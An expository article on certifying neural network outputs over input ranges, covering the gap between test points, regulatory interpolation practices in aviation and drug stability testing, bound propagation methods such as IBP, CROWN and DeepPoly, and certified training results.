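# Certified bounds between test points in the safety verification of neural networks

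## Tests at points and claims about ranges

Neural network verification means proving facts about every output a neural network can produce on a stated set of inputs. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the outputs are close to those in a set of examples. Engineers usually judge the result by running it on further examples. That is enough for film recommendations, but a component that advises a pilot to climb needs a regulator's approval for a whole range of speeds, heights and distances, and the examples, however many there are, are only separate points in that range. Verification methods compute limits on the output that hold across the range, so they can replace some testing. Aviation regulators and aircraft manufacturers have studied most thoroughly how much testing these methods can replace, and under what conditions.

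A *test point* is a single input at which someone runs the system and checks the output. A *box* is a set of inputs in which each variable lies between a lower and an upper limit. For example, airspeeds from 150 to 250 knots combined with altitudes from 2,000 to 10,000 feet form a box in two variables. A *certified bound* is a computed limit on the output that provably holds for every input in a stated set, usually a box. The bound can be loose, so if an output stays between 2 and 3, then 0 and 10 are correct certified bounds for it. Whether they are useful depends on the limit the output must not cross. The distance from an output to that limit is the *margin*.

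A verification method is *sound* if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. A method that returns "undecided" for every property is sound but useless. A method is *complete* if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds an input that violates it. A safety argument depends on soundness, while completeness affects only how often the engineer gets an answer.

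The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of declared conditions under which the developer intends an AI component to work, such as kinds of runway, weather, traffic and speeds. The ODD describes the world, often in words, whereas a box is a set of numerical inputs to the network. A bound on a box therefore covers the whole ODD only if the box contains every input that the declared conditions can produce.

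### A spike between the test points

Take a network with one input x, which runs from 0 to 1, and three hidden units. Each unit applies the function ReLU, which returns its argument if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The output is

f(x) = 1 − 500·[ReLU(x−0.501) − 2·ReLU(x−0.505) + ReLU(x−0.509)].

Suppose that safety requires an output of at least 0. An engineer tests the network at 101 points, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and gets exactly 1 every time, so the margin is 1 at each point. Yet the network outputs −1 at 0.505, between two test points, so it is unsafe there.

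Up to x = 0.501 all three ReLU terms are 0, so the output is 1. From 0.501 to 0.505 only the first term is active, and the output is 1 − 500·(x−0.501), which falls from 1 to −1. At 0.505 the second term becomes active with twice the weight and the opposite sign, so the output rises again and reaches 1 at 0.509. Beyond that the output stays at 1 because the terms cancel: (x−0.501) − 2·(x−0.505) + (x−0.509) = 0. The output is below the safety limit for every x between 0.503 and 0.507, but the nearest test points are at 0.50 and 0.51.

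A grid ten times finer would contain 0.505 and catch this spike, but it would miss a narrower one. Wherever the engineer puts N test points, they leave a gap at least 1/(N+1) long somewhere between 0 and 1. Choose a centre c in the middle of that gap, a half-width w small enough to fit inside it, and any depth D. The network

1 − (D/w)·[ReLU(x−c+w) − 2·ReLU(x−c) + ReLU(x−c−w)]

then returns 1 at every test point and 1 − D at c. Nothing limits D. A finite set of test results, taken alone, is therefore compatible with any output whatever at the inputs in between, and a claim about the range needs a further premise.

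The spike is hand-made, so it is fair to object that nobody would train a network to do this. But the objection assumes something about what training produces, and that assumption needs evidence other than the 101 results, which are the same with or without the spike. A finer grid is also impractical when there are more inputs, since 101 values for each of five variables already give about 10.5 billion points. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, similarly observed that for all but the most trivial programs, the distinct input combinations outnumber any feasible set of tests by many orders of magnitude.

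The unsafe stretch takes up 0.4% of the range, so 101 test points drawn uniformly at random miss it with a probability of about 67%, and 1,000 points with a probability of about 2%. A long run of random tests without failures supports a claim that failures are rare if the network in service meets inputs in the same proportions as the tester drew them. It doesn't support a claim about every input, and random testing takes too long to demonstrate the low failure rates that aviation demands. Butler and Finelli worked this out at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, for a system with a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

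The weights show where the function f bends. Between bends it is a straight line, so its lowest and highest values on any range must lie at a bend or an end. For the range from 0 to 1 there are only five such points, 0, 0.501, 0.505, 0.509 and 1, and the outputs there are 1, 1, −1, 1 and 1. The certified bounds are therefore −1 and 1, and the network fails the requirement. On the box from 0 to 0.5, the same reasoning gives a lower bound of 1, so the requirement holds for every input there. Five runs of the network settle what 101 could not, because the straightness of f between those five points follows from the weights and doesn't have to be assumed. Large networks have far too many bends to list, so verifying them requires cleverer methods.

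### Why engineers could interpolate, and how software broke the habit

Engineers have long inferred how a system behaves between test points, and for much of the physical world they had good reason. Dick Hamlet's talk *Continuity in Software Systems* begins with a lever under a force F. The engineer measures the stress at several forces, finds it below the level at which the lever fails, and relies on continuity for the forces in between. The stress in a piece of steel rises steadily with the load, so it would be very strange for a lever to hold at every measured force and snap at one between them. Analogue control equipment, built from amplifiers and resistors, mostly behaves continuously too. Some physical systems do change abruptly. Wings stall, columns buckle, and structures resonate in narrow bands of frequency, but engineers have studied these effects for a long time and can usually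 work out where to look for them.

A conditional statement in a program, such as one that does one thing if x exceeds 0.5 and another otherwise, can turn two inputs that differ only in the last digit into unrelated outputs. In the 1980s the software engineer David Parnas traced the difficulty of making software reliable to this discontinuity in the mathematical functions that describe it. What tests could establish about such software remained an open question. *Evaluation of safety-critical software* (Parnas, van Schouwen and Kwan, 1990) counted the methods for testing the reliability and trustworthiness of software among the most controversial issues of the day.

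Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that engineers cannot use continuity assumptions to validate software. They explained that software fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events, whereas a mechanical part typically fails under too much of some identifiable stress. A tester can load a lever to its maximum and treat lighter loads as easier cases, but a program's inputs often cannot be ordered from easier to harder in this way.

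Hamlet takes a less strict view, pointing out that a program computes a polynomial along any single path, so jumps can occur only at the boundaries between paths. A tester can check such a boundary by comparing the outputs on its two sides, without knowing the correct output. The two positions are largely compatible, since a tester cannot assume that programs are continuous but may be able to prove that a particular one is. Researchers have since built largely automatic tools for such proofs.

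Continuity must be defined carefully for programs because digital inputs move in steps. Under the textbook definition, a function is continuous at a point if its output stays within any chosen tolerance once the input is close enough to that point. Where inputs are separate values, "close enough" can always mean the point itself, so every program would count as continuous. Hamlet borrows a substitute for functions on whole numbers from Rosenfeld, which amounts to requiring that neighbouring inputs give outputs at most 1 apart. Addition can break this requirement. A program that returns x meets it, but the sum of two such programs, x + x, violates it everywhere because the outputs go up in twos.

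The more serious difficulty is that even continuity would not be enough. Hamlet adds that to cover the space between samples, the engineer needs something like a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the output can change per unit of change in the input. ReLU bends a line without breaking it, so networks like the spike network avoid the discontinuities that conditional statements can introduce. The function f is therefore continuous at every x from 0 to 1, but the 101 tests still put no bound on its output between the test points.

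One response to discontinuity was to stop extrapolating from tests when the stakes are highest. The textbook chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a scheme by Bev Littlewood and John Rushby for systems with two channels. Channel A does the system's main work and is as complicated as it has to be. Channel B can do little more than bring the system into a safe state, and is simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning that it fails on no input. They showed that the probability that the system fails on a random demand is at most the probability that A fails multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect. Statistical testing can support an estimate for A, while the estimate for B rests on formal checks and on judgement about how those checks might have gone wrong.

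The chapter's worked example sets both figures at one in a thousand, so their product is one in a million. It then adds one in 100,000 for causes that defeat both channels together, which is the lowest value the British nuclear industry allows anyone to claim. The total remaining risk is about 1.1 in 100,000, and roughly nine-tenths of it comes from common causes. The chapter's leading example of a common cause is a misunderstanding of what the system is supposed to do, and a proof that B conforms to its specification does not protect against a mistaken specification.

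### Regulators already infer results between test points

For decades, regulators have accepted evidence at individual points as support for claims about ranges. Under § 25.21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Proof of compliance*, a manufacturer must show that a transport aeroplane meets each flight requirement at every appropriate combination of weight and centre of gravity within the range of loading conditions for which the manufacturer seeks approval. The evidence can be tests on an aeroplane of that type, or calculations based on test results and equally accurate. The manufacturer must also investigate each probable combination systematically, but only "if compliance cannot be reasonably inferred from combinations investigated". The corresponding section for large helicopters, § 29.21, has the same clause.

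The clause must rely on an unstated premise, that an aeroplane's handling and performance vary gradually enough with its loading for the tested combinations to represent nearby ones. Aerodynamics and long experience of flight testing support that premise, and the word "reasonably" leaves the manufacturer and the regulator to judge how strong the support is. Two other paragraphs of the section reduce the risk of error. One requires the crew to keep parameters such as weight, airspeed and power close to their critical values during flight tests, which presupposes that someone knows which values are critical. The other applies where the flight characteristics depend on a stability augmentation system or any other automatic or power-operated system. The inference from one loading to another does not by itself cover such systems, and the manufacturer must also show compliance with two further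 sections.

Drug regulators rely on a similar inference and have put its premise in writing. A manufacturer that sells a tablet in several strengths and bottle sizes has to show how long each version keeps. The drug regulators of the European Union, Japan and the United States agree on technical requirements through an international body, ICH. Its guideline Q1D, *Bracketing and Matrixing Designs for Stability Testing of New Drug Substances* (2002), permits a design called bracketing, in which the manufacturer tests only the extremes. In the guideline's example, the product comes in strengths of 50, 75 and 100 mg and in containers of 15, 100 and 500 ml, which makes nine combinations. The manufacturer tests the four combinations that pair the lowest or highest strength with the smallest or largest container, using three batches of each at every time point, and does not test the other five.

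The stated assumption is that the stability of the extremes represents the stability of everything between them. If the extremes differ, the manufacturer must treat the intermediate versions as no more stable than the least stable extreme. Mathematically, this assumes that the lowest value on the range lies at a corner. Interpolation would need a stronger assumption, because this one implies only that the 75 mg tablet's value is no lower than the lowest corner, not what that value is.

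ICH also says that bracketing is inappropriate if the manufacturer cannot demonstrate that the chosen strengths or sizes are the extremes. When container size and fill both vary, the largest and smallest containers may not be the extreme cases, because what matters may be wall thickness, the ratio of surface to volume, or the rate at which water vapour gets in. Bracketing is also generally unsuitable if the strengths contain different inactive ingredients. A bracketing test of the spike network would run it at 0 and at 1, and the output would be 1 both times. These inputs are the extremes of the range, but the premise of bracketing is still false because an extreme input need not give an extreme output.

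Q1D also describes matrixing, in which the manufacturer tests a different subset of the combinations at each time point. When the subsets vary only over time, the manufacturer can detect differences in the rate of decay about as well as with a full design. ICH attributes this to the assumption that change over time is linear and to the fact that the manufacturer still tests every combination at the start and at the last time point before submission. The linearity assumption is an interpolation assumption in the strict sense, because it specifies the shape of the curve between measurements.

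These guidelines are not law, but regional regulators build them into their own frameworks, which makes them mandatory in effect, as *Which GMP Requirements Apply to Stability Studies in the Pharmaceutical Industry?* explains. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* reports that the final version of a consolidated guideline came out on 26 November 2026, with several changes from the April 2025 draft. It supersedes Q1A to Q1F, including Q1D, as the European Medicines Agency's *ICH Q1 guideline on stability testing of drug substances and drug products* confirms. The 2025 draft, ICH's *Stability Studies for Drug Substances and Drug Products*, kept the bracketing assumption and the duty to demonstrate the extremes almost word for word. It also distinguished interpolation from extrapolation. The data provide some check on the assumed pattern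 of change within the period that the measurements cover, but none beyond it.

### The network, the reference function and the physical system

The aeroplane and the tablet are physical systems, and the premises about them concern nature and manufacture. A neural network involves three objects that need to be distinguished, because what holds between the test points for one may not hold for another.

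The *network* is a mathematical function with known weights. Its behaviour between test points can be calculated, as the five-point argument showed, and with a certified bound engineers don't need to assume anything about it. The *reference function* gives the correct output for each input. Engineers often know it only at certain *reference points*, where somebody has run a slow simulation or taken a measurement. To make claims about its values in between, they need an *interpolation assumption*, a premise about how a function behaves between known points. The *physical system* is the aircraft with its sensors, its actuators and the air around it.

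Suppose that the engineer repairs the spike network by deleting its three hidden units, so that the output is now 1 for every x and the certified lower and upper bounds are both 1. Suppose also that the correct output is 1 at all 101 reference points. If the reference function stays at 1 between those points, the repaired network is right everywhere. If it has a narrow dip to −1 at 0.505, perhaps because the right manoeuvre changes in some rare geometry, the repaired network is wrong there and the original was right. The bounds are valid in both cases, and no analysis of the weights can show which case holds.

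A network that matches a correct reference function can still give the wrong output in flight if its input is wrong. Suppose x is an airspeed reading on a scale from 0 to 1, and ice on the sensor turns a true value of 0.7 into a reading of 0.3. The network can stay within its certified bounds and return exactly the output that the reference function gives for 0.3, even though the aircraft is flying at 0.7 and needs a different output.

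## How interval and linear bounds pass through a neural network

Listing the bends works for the spike network because it has one input and three hidden units. In a larger network, each ReLU unit that can be either on or off within the range can double the number of cases. Proving such properties exactly for ReLU networks is NP-complete in general, as Singh, Laurel and colleagues note in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (2025). Every known exact method can therefore take exponentially long on some networks.

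Bound propagation avoids listing cases, but the output range it computes may be too wide. It starts with a box of inputs. At each layer of the network, it replaces the set of values that can occur with a simpler set that contains them all, so the last set contains every possible output. Intervals are the simplest choice. Linear bounds take more computation, but they capture how quantities vary together.

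### Interval bound propagation

Most networks alternate two operations. A linear layer multiplies a vector of inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b. An activation function such as ReLU then changes each of the resulting numbers separately. *Interval bound propagation* (IBP) passes a lower and an upper limit for every number through both operations. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, set out the steps as follows:

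1. From the lower limits l and the upper limits u, compute the centre μ = (l + u)/2 and the radius r = (u − l)/2.
2. Across the linear layer, the centre becomes Wμ + b and the radius becomes |W|r, where |W| is the matrix W without its minus signs.
3. Subtract the new radius from the new centre to get the new lower limits, and add it to get the new upper limits.
4. Apply the activation function to both sets of limits, and go on to the next layer.

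The result encloses every output, which can be proved one layer at a time. Any input in the box equals μ + d, where each component d_j is at most r_j in absolute value. Output i of the linear layer is then (Wμ + b)_i + Σ_j W_ij d_j. The sum is at most Σ_j |W_ij| r_j in absolute value, which is component i of |W|r, so the output lies within that distance of the new centre. ReLU is non-decreasing, so if l ≤ y ≤ u, then ReLU(l) ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ ReLU(u). The same is true of any increasing activation function, such as tanh or the sigmoid. The limits after each layer are therefore correct if the limits before it are, and the limits on the network's input are correct because they define the box.

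This argument holds however the network was trained, and a computer can check it. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) implements both IBP and the linear bounds described below in the proof assistant Lean, which also checks bounds computed by outside tools before accepting them. The argument assumes exact arithmetic, so the rounding errors of real computers need separate treatment.

IBP needs only two matrix multiplications per layer, so bounding a whole box takes about as much computation as running the network on two inputs.

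Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 1, two hidden units, and the output

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1).

The box has centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. The first hidden unit receives x, which lies between 0 and 1. The second receives 2x − 1, which has centre 2·0.5 − 1 = 0 and radius 2·0.5 = 1, so it lies between −1 and 1. After ReLU, both units have limits 0 and 1, so each has centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. The output layer has weights 1 and −1, so the output has centre 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and radius 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which gives certified bounds of −1 and 1.

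The true range is [0, 0.5], a quarter as wide as the IBP range. Up to x = 0.5 the second term is 0, so f(x) = x, which rises from 0 to 0.5. Beyond that, f(x) = x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x, which falls back to 0.

### Where intervals lose precision

The output could be −1 only if ReLU(x) were 0 and ReLU(2x − 1) were 1, which would require x to be both 0 and 1. IBP cannot rule this out because it keeps only the lower and upper bounds of each hidden unit, not the units' shared dependence on x. In the final subtraction, it therefore pairs the smallest value of one term with the largest value of the other.

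Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, call this the dependency problem. They illustrate it with a quantity that must never be positive if a controller is to be stable, written in two algebraically equal forms and evaluated over the same input ranges. For the expanded form, interval arithmetic gives a range from −5.75 to 1.5, which leaves open whether the quantity can be positive. The factored form repeats its variables less often, so it gives a tighter range, from −5 to 0, which proves that the quantity is never positive.

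Interval bounds are exact for each output of a single linear layer, because some corner of the input box attains each limit. They become loose when the next layer combines outputs that cannot reach their limits together. For example, if one layer turns a and b into a + b and a − b, and a second layer does the same to those outputs, the result is 2a and 2b. If a and b both have radius 1, the true radius of each final output is 2, but IBP gives 2 after the first layer and 4 after the second. Ten such pairs of layers in a row make the interval 1,024 times too wide. Adding ReLUs between the layers does not change this if the biases are large enough to keep every ReLU active.

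*Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) calls this growth the "wrapping effect". In the example, the first layer rotates a square of inputs into a diamond, and IBP encloses the diamond in a larger square, which the next layer rotates again. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) also describes over-approximations that grow from layer to layer. Intervals can therefore be good enough for a shallow network or a small box but useless for a deep network over a wide operating range.

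### Enclosing ReLU between two lines

*Linear relaxation* carries linear functions through the network in place of plain numbers. Linear layers cause no difficulty, because a weighted sum of linear functions is again linear. ReLU needs an approximation only if its argument y can be either negative or positive. If y lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above 0, then

α·y ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u·(y − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

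The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and the graph lies on or below it between those points. The lower line, αy, passes through the origin. It is at most y when y is positive and at most 0 when y is negative, so it never exceeds ReLU(y). When l is 0 or more, ReLU(y) is y, and when u is 0 or less, ReLU(y) is 0, so neither case needs an approximation.

Two groups developed this relaxation at about the same time. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) called their method CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, and Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) called theirs DeepPoly in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. CROWN also covers curved activation functions such as tanh. Where the curve bends downwards, a tangent lies above it and a chord below it, and the reverse holds where it bends upwards.

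In the two-ReLU example, the second hidden unit has l = −1 and u = 1. Its upper line is (y + 1)/2, which equals x because y = 2x − 1. So ReLU(2x − 1) ≤ x for every x from 0 to 1. The first hidden unit's input is never negative, so ReLU(x) = x. Subtracting gives f(x) ≥ x − x = 0. IBP gave a lower bound of −1, whereas the linear bound is exact because the two x terms cancel.

The upper bound on f needs the lower line because the second term is subtracted. With α = 1/2, the lower line is (2x − 1)/2 = x − 0.5, so f(x) ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, which is also exact.

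In a deeper network, back-substitution works backwards from the output. To find an upper limit, it writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden units, then replaces each unit with its upper line if the weight is positive and its lower line if the weight is negative. This gives a weighted sum of the units one layer back, and the process repeats until only the network's inputs remain. The limit of this linear function over the input box is easy to compute with the same centre-and-radius step that IBP uses. Back-substitution takes that step only once, after all possible cancellation between terms, whereas IBP takes it at every layer.

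The lines for each hidden unit depend on its limits l and u, so the program must first bound every hidden unit with a separate back-substitution. Zhang and colleagues put the total at on the order of m²n³ operations for m layers of n units, while IBP needs on the order of mn² for one box. Zhang and colleagues still bounded a network with more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core.

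Singh and colleagues explain DeepPoly on a small network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The first hidden layer computes s = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and t = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the second computes v = ReLU(s + t) and w = ReLU(s − t). The outputs are A = v + w + 1 and B = w, and the task is to prove that A always exceeds B. With intervals, s and t each lie between 0 and 2, which gives an upper bound of 4 for s + t. DeepPoly uses the linear upper bounds s ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and t ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. Adding them cancels x₂ and gives s + t ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3, while the true maximum is 2. For A, intervals give an upper bound of 7 and DeepPoly gives 5.5, while the true maximum is 5.

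The program can prove that A exceeds B by subtracting the outputs before bounding them. A − B equals v + 1, because w cancels, and v is never negative, so A exceeds B by at least 1. Comparing separate bounds on the outputs doesn't prove this, even with the better limits, because they allow A to be as low as 1 and B as high as 2. Gowal and colleagues also subtract first when they use intervals, by merging the subtraction into the network's last linear layer. This adds almost no computation and helps whenever the requirement concerns which output is the largest.

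### Choosing the slope

Every α between 0 and 1 gives a correct lower line, but not every α gives a good bound. In the two-ReLU example the upper bound for a general α is

f(x) ≤ x − α(2x − 1) = (1 − 2α)x + α.

This is a straight line in x, so its maximum on [0, 1] is at one of the ends, where it equals α or 1 − α. The certified upper bound is the larger of the two. It is 1 at α = 0, falls to 1/2 at α = 1/2 and rises back to 1 at α = 1.

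Both CROWN and DeepPoly choose α by a fixed rule that minimises the area between the two lines. The rule sets α to 1 if u is larger than |l| and to 0 if it is smaller. It works well on average. Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with an earlier method, Fast-Lin, which always sets α to u/(u − l) so that the two lines are parallel. On 100 images of handwritten digits and a network with four layers of 1,024 units, they measured the largest amount by which every pixel could change while the bounds still proved that the network would not switch to a randomly chosen other digit. CROWN's average was 21% larger than Fast-Lin's, but it took 3.6 seconds per image instead of 1.5. For a seven-layer network on colour photographs, the gain was 26%.

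The area rule fails in the two-ReLU example. Because l and u are equal in magnitude, the area between the lines is 1 for every α. CROWN breaks the tie with α = 1 and DeepPoly with α = 0, and both get an upper bound of 1, twice the true maximum. Fast-Lin's slope happens to be 1/2, which gives the exact maximum. The rule fails because area measures how well the lines fit a single unit, while the tightness of the final bound depends on how that unit's line combines with the rest of the output.

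A better approach is to optimise α for the bound. The program computes the bound, works out how it would change if each slope changed slightly, adjusts the slopes in the direction that tightens it, and repeats. Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the program can stop after any step. A larger network has one slope for every undecided ReLU, and the best slopes for an upper bound usually differ from the best ones for a lower bound, so the program optimises them separately. The α in the name of the widely used verifier αβ-CROWN refers to these slopes.

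Optimising the slopes does not always tighten a bound. In the two-input network, it cannot bring the upper bound of 3 on s + t closer to the true maximum of 2, because that bound uses only upper lines, which contain no α. The remaining error comes from enclosing s and t separately, without using the fact that x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ cannot both be large. Removing it requires either enclosing several units together or splitting the input range into smaller boxes.

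### Zonotopes, star sets and the price of precision

A *zonotope* describes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each of which lies between −1 and 1. The input of the two-ReLU network becomes x = 0.5 + 0.5e₁, so 2x − 1 is e₁. For an undecided ReLU, the usual method bounds the output between two parallel lines, as Fast-Lin does, and adds a new unknown for the position between them. ReLU(2x − 1) then becomes 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂. The e₁ terms cancel in the subtraction, leaving f = 0.25 − 0.25e₂. This gives the exact range, 0 to 0.5. The parallel lines do worse on the two-input network, where they give s + t a lower limit of −1 although ReLU never returns a negative number.

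A *star set* adds linear constraints on the unknowns, so it can use two lower lines for the same ReLU, 0 and y, together with the upper line. These three lines form a triangle, the tightest convex enclosure of a single ReLU. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) contrasts this triangle with the rectangle that IBP uses. For l = −1 and u = 1, the rectangle has an area of 2, the region between CROWN's two lines an area of 1, and the triangle an area of 0.5. Singh and colleagues deliberately left the second lower line out of DeepPoly because the number of constraints could grow rapidly as the analysis moves through the network. Finding each limit with a star set requires solving a linear programme, an optimisation problem with linear constraints. An exact version splits the set in two at every undecided ReLU, so the number of sets can double each time.

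The table compares the methods on the two small networks.

| Method | Range of f (true: 0 to 0.5) | Range of s + t (true: 0 to 2) | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 to 1 | 0 to 4 | About two runs of the network |
| Linear bounds, DeepPoly's slopes | 0 to 1 | 0 to 3 | A back-substitution for every hidden unit |
| Linear bounds, optimised slopes | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 3 | The same, repeated at each optimisation step |
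| Zonotopes | 0 to 0.5 | −1 to 3 | One forward pass, with a new unknown for every undecided ReLU |
| Star sets, approximate version | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 3 | A linear programme for each limit |

The methods don't form a strict ranking. Zonotopes give tighter bounds than DeepPoly's slopes on f but looser ones on s + t. Linear bounds can also be looser than intervals. With CROWN's choice of α = 1 in a tie, the lower limit of s + t would be −2, while IBP gives 0. Since both limits are correct, a program can compute both and keep the tighter one.

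More precise descriptions are possible, but they take more computation. Harapanahalli and colleagues mention Taylor models, which use polynomials where CROWN uses straight lines. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* encloses each layer's values in a many-sided shape and solves a separate optimisation problem for the position of each side, so adding sides tightens the fit but lengthens the calculation. Zhang and colleagues solved a linear programme for every unit of some small networks, which took orders of magnitude longer than CROWN, and CROWN's bounds were as good or better. For large networks, the faster methods are often the only practical ones. Singh, Laurel and colleagues report that methods designed for neural networks have handled up to a million units, or more than 100 layers.

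### When a bound is too loose to decide

Suppose that safety requires f(x) to be at least −0.5. IBP's lower bound of −1 does not prove this, but the linear lower bound of 0 does. A lower bound below the limit leaves the property undecided. It does not show that any input violates the limit, and here the network cannot output −1 at all. Singh and colleagues explain in their 2025 monograph that verifiers of this kind are sound but not complete.

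Proving a violation usually requires finding an input that causes one. If f(x) must stay at or below 0.4, a certified upper bound of 0.5 leaves the question open, but running the network at x = 0.5 gives an output of 0.5, which violates the requirement. One failing test is enough to disprove a claim about a range, and a true claim can be proved with a sufficiently tight bound. A bound can disprove a claim only when it shows that every input fails. For example, if the output had to be at least 0.6, the upper bound of 0.5 would show that the network never meets the requirement.

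In a safety argument, an undecided property counts as unproved, however good the network is. The engineer can try a tighter method, divide the range into smaller boxes, or change the network so that its bounds are tighter.

### Training a network to have tight bounds

Two networks can compute the same function and still have very different bounds. On the range from 0 to 1, the network

g(x) = 0.5 − ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x)

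gives exactly the same outputs as f. Each of its ReLU terms has limits 0 and 0.5, so IBP bounds the output between −0.5 and 0.5, half the width that it gives for f. Wrapping the whole expression in one more ReLU changes no output on this range, because g is never negative there, but it raises the lower bound to 0. The IBP bounds are then exact. Nobody has improved the method or altered the function in this example, only the weights and the layers.

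*Certified training* searches for such weights automatically by including the bounds in the error that training minimises. Gowal and colleagues trained networks that classify images by giving each class a score and picking the highest. Around each training image they placed a box in which every pixel could change by up to ε, and they ran IBP on it. They took the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limits for all others as the worst-case scores. Training minimised a weighted sum of two errors, one for the ordinary scores and one for the worst-case scores. Loose bounds increase the second error even if the network classifies every image in the box correctly, so training tightens the bounds as well as reducing the network's real sensitivity to small changes. To keep training stable, the researchers began with ε = 0 and only the ordinary error, then gradually increased ε and the weight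 on the worst-case error.

An exact solver then checked the trained networks, with a limit of ten minutes per image. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, IBP alone failed to certify 8.21% of the test images, and the solver failed on 8.05%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the figures were 68.44% and 67.96% for ε = 8/255, which is eight of the 255 steps in a pixel's brightness. The gap was wider for ε = 2/255, at 55.88% against 49.98%. So when a network has been trained with IBP, IBP often certifies nearly as many images as an exact solver, even though it is the crudest method.

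Networks trained with IBP are much less accurate on CIFAR-10, however. Ordinary training gave a test error of 16.66%, while IBP training gave errors on unaltered images of 29.84% for ε = 2/255 and 50.51% for ε = 8/255. On the easier handwritten digits, the error rose only from 0.65% to 1.66%, even when the network was trained with ε = 0.4. Accuracy falls because smaller weights always narrow the intervals, by reducing |W|r, but also make the network less able to tell inputs apart. As the 2025 monograph points out, a classifier that gives every image the same label has perfect bounds but is useless.

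Tighter bounds have mostly not trained better networks in image classification, even though loose bounds reduce accuracy. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) attributes the preference for IBP in training to its favourable optimisation properties, and notes that tighter bounds are preferred within exact verifiers. Complicated bounds make the training problem harder to optimise, which can lead to worse weights. IBP is also faster, which matters because training computes the bounds at every step. On a small network, one pass through the training images took Gowal and colleagues 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP and two minutes with a rival method based on tighter bounds.

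Researchers have since used both kinds of bounds outside image classification. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* adds penalties based on IBP bounds when training surrogates, which are networks that replace a slower calculation. Harapanahalli and colleagues used CROWN's linear bounds to train a flight controller for a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. It took them under ten minutes to obtain a controller with a proved region of stability.

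#### The 2026 re-evaluation

Later methods for image classifiers were designed to recover some of the lost accuracy. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the output. SABR runs IBP on a smaller box inside the full one, placed where a search has found a difficult input. MTL-IBP mixes the IBP error with the error at such an input. SABR's training bounds are not sound for the full box because the smaller box leaves out some inputs, but this is acceptable as long as a sound verifier checks the finished network.

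Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, questioned how much these methods had improved on IBP. Each method has settings that trade accuracy on unaltered images against certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network provably classifies correctly throughout the box. Earlier researchers had usually tuned each method to a single point on that trade-off and compared only those points. Kaulen and colleagues ran an automated search over all the settings, with 300 trials per method and benchmark, and checked the best networks with αβ-CROWN. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results beside earlier published ones. Each cell gives the accuracy on unaltered images, then the certified accuracy, in per cent.

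| Method | ε = 2/255, earlier | ε = 2/255, retuned | ε = 8/255, earlier | ε = 8/255, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84 / 52.85 | 71.40 / 55.54 | 48.94 / 34.97 | 52.59 / 35.09 |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 76.78 / 59.86 | 46.29 / 33.38 | 55.11 / 33.77 |
| SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 81.96 / 64.11 | 52.38 / 35.13 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 79.95 / 63.99 | 53.35 / 35.44 | 55.29 / 34.49 |

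The older methods had been poorly tuned. With better tuning, CROWN-IBP gained more than five percentage points on both measures for the smaller box. SABR and MTL-IBP are still clearly ahead there, so the newer ideas help when ε is small. For the larger box, all four methods reach a certified accuracy of about 34% or 35%, and their accuracies on unaltered images differ modestly. Gowal and colleagues had already reached 32% in 2018 with a different network. Progress has nearly stopped on larger boxes, which matter most for covering an operating range.

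Even these figures somewhat overstate the methods' performance. Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings on the same test images they used to report the results, a common practice that they themselves call "clearly problematic". When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with separate images for tuning, every method did worse at ε = 2/255. They also found that cutting the time limit per image from 1,000 to 100 seconds left the best trade-offs on CIFAR-10 unchanged. For MTL-IBP with ε = 2/255, the shorter limit reduced the total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208.

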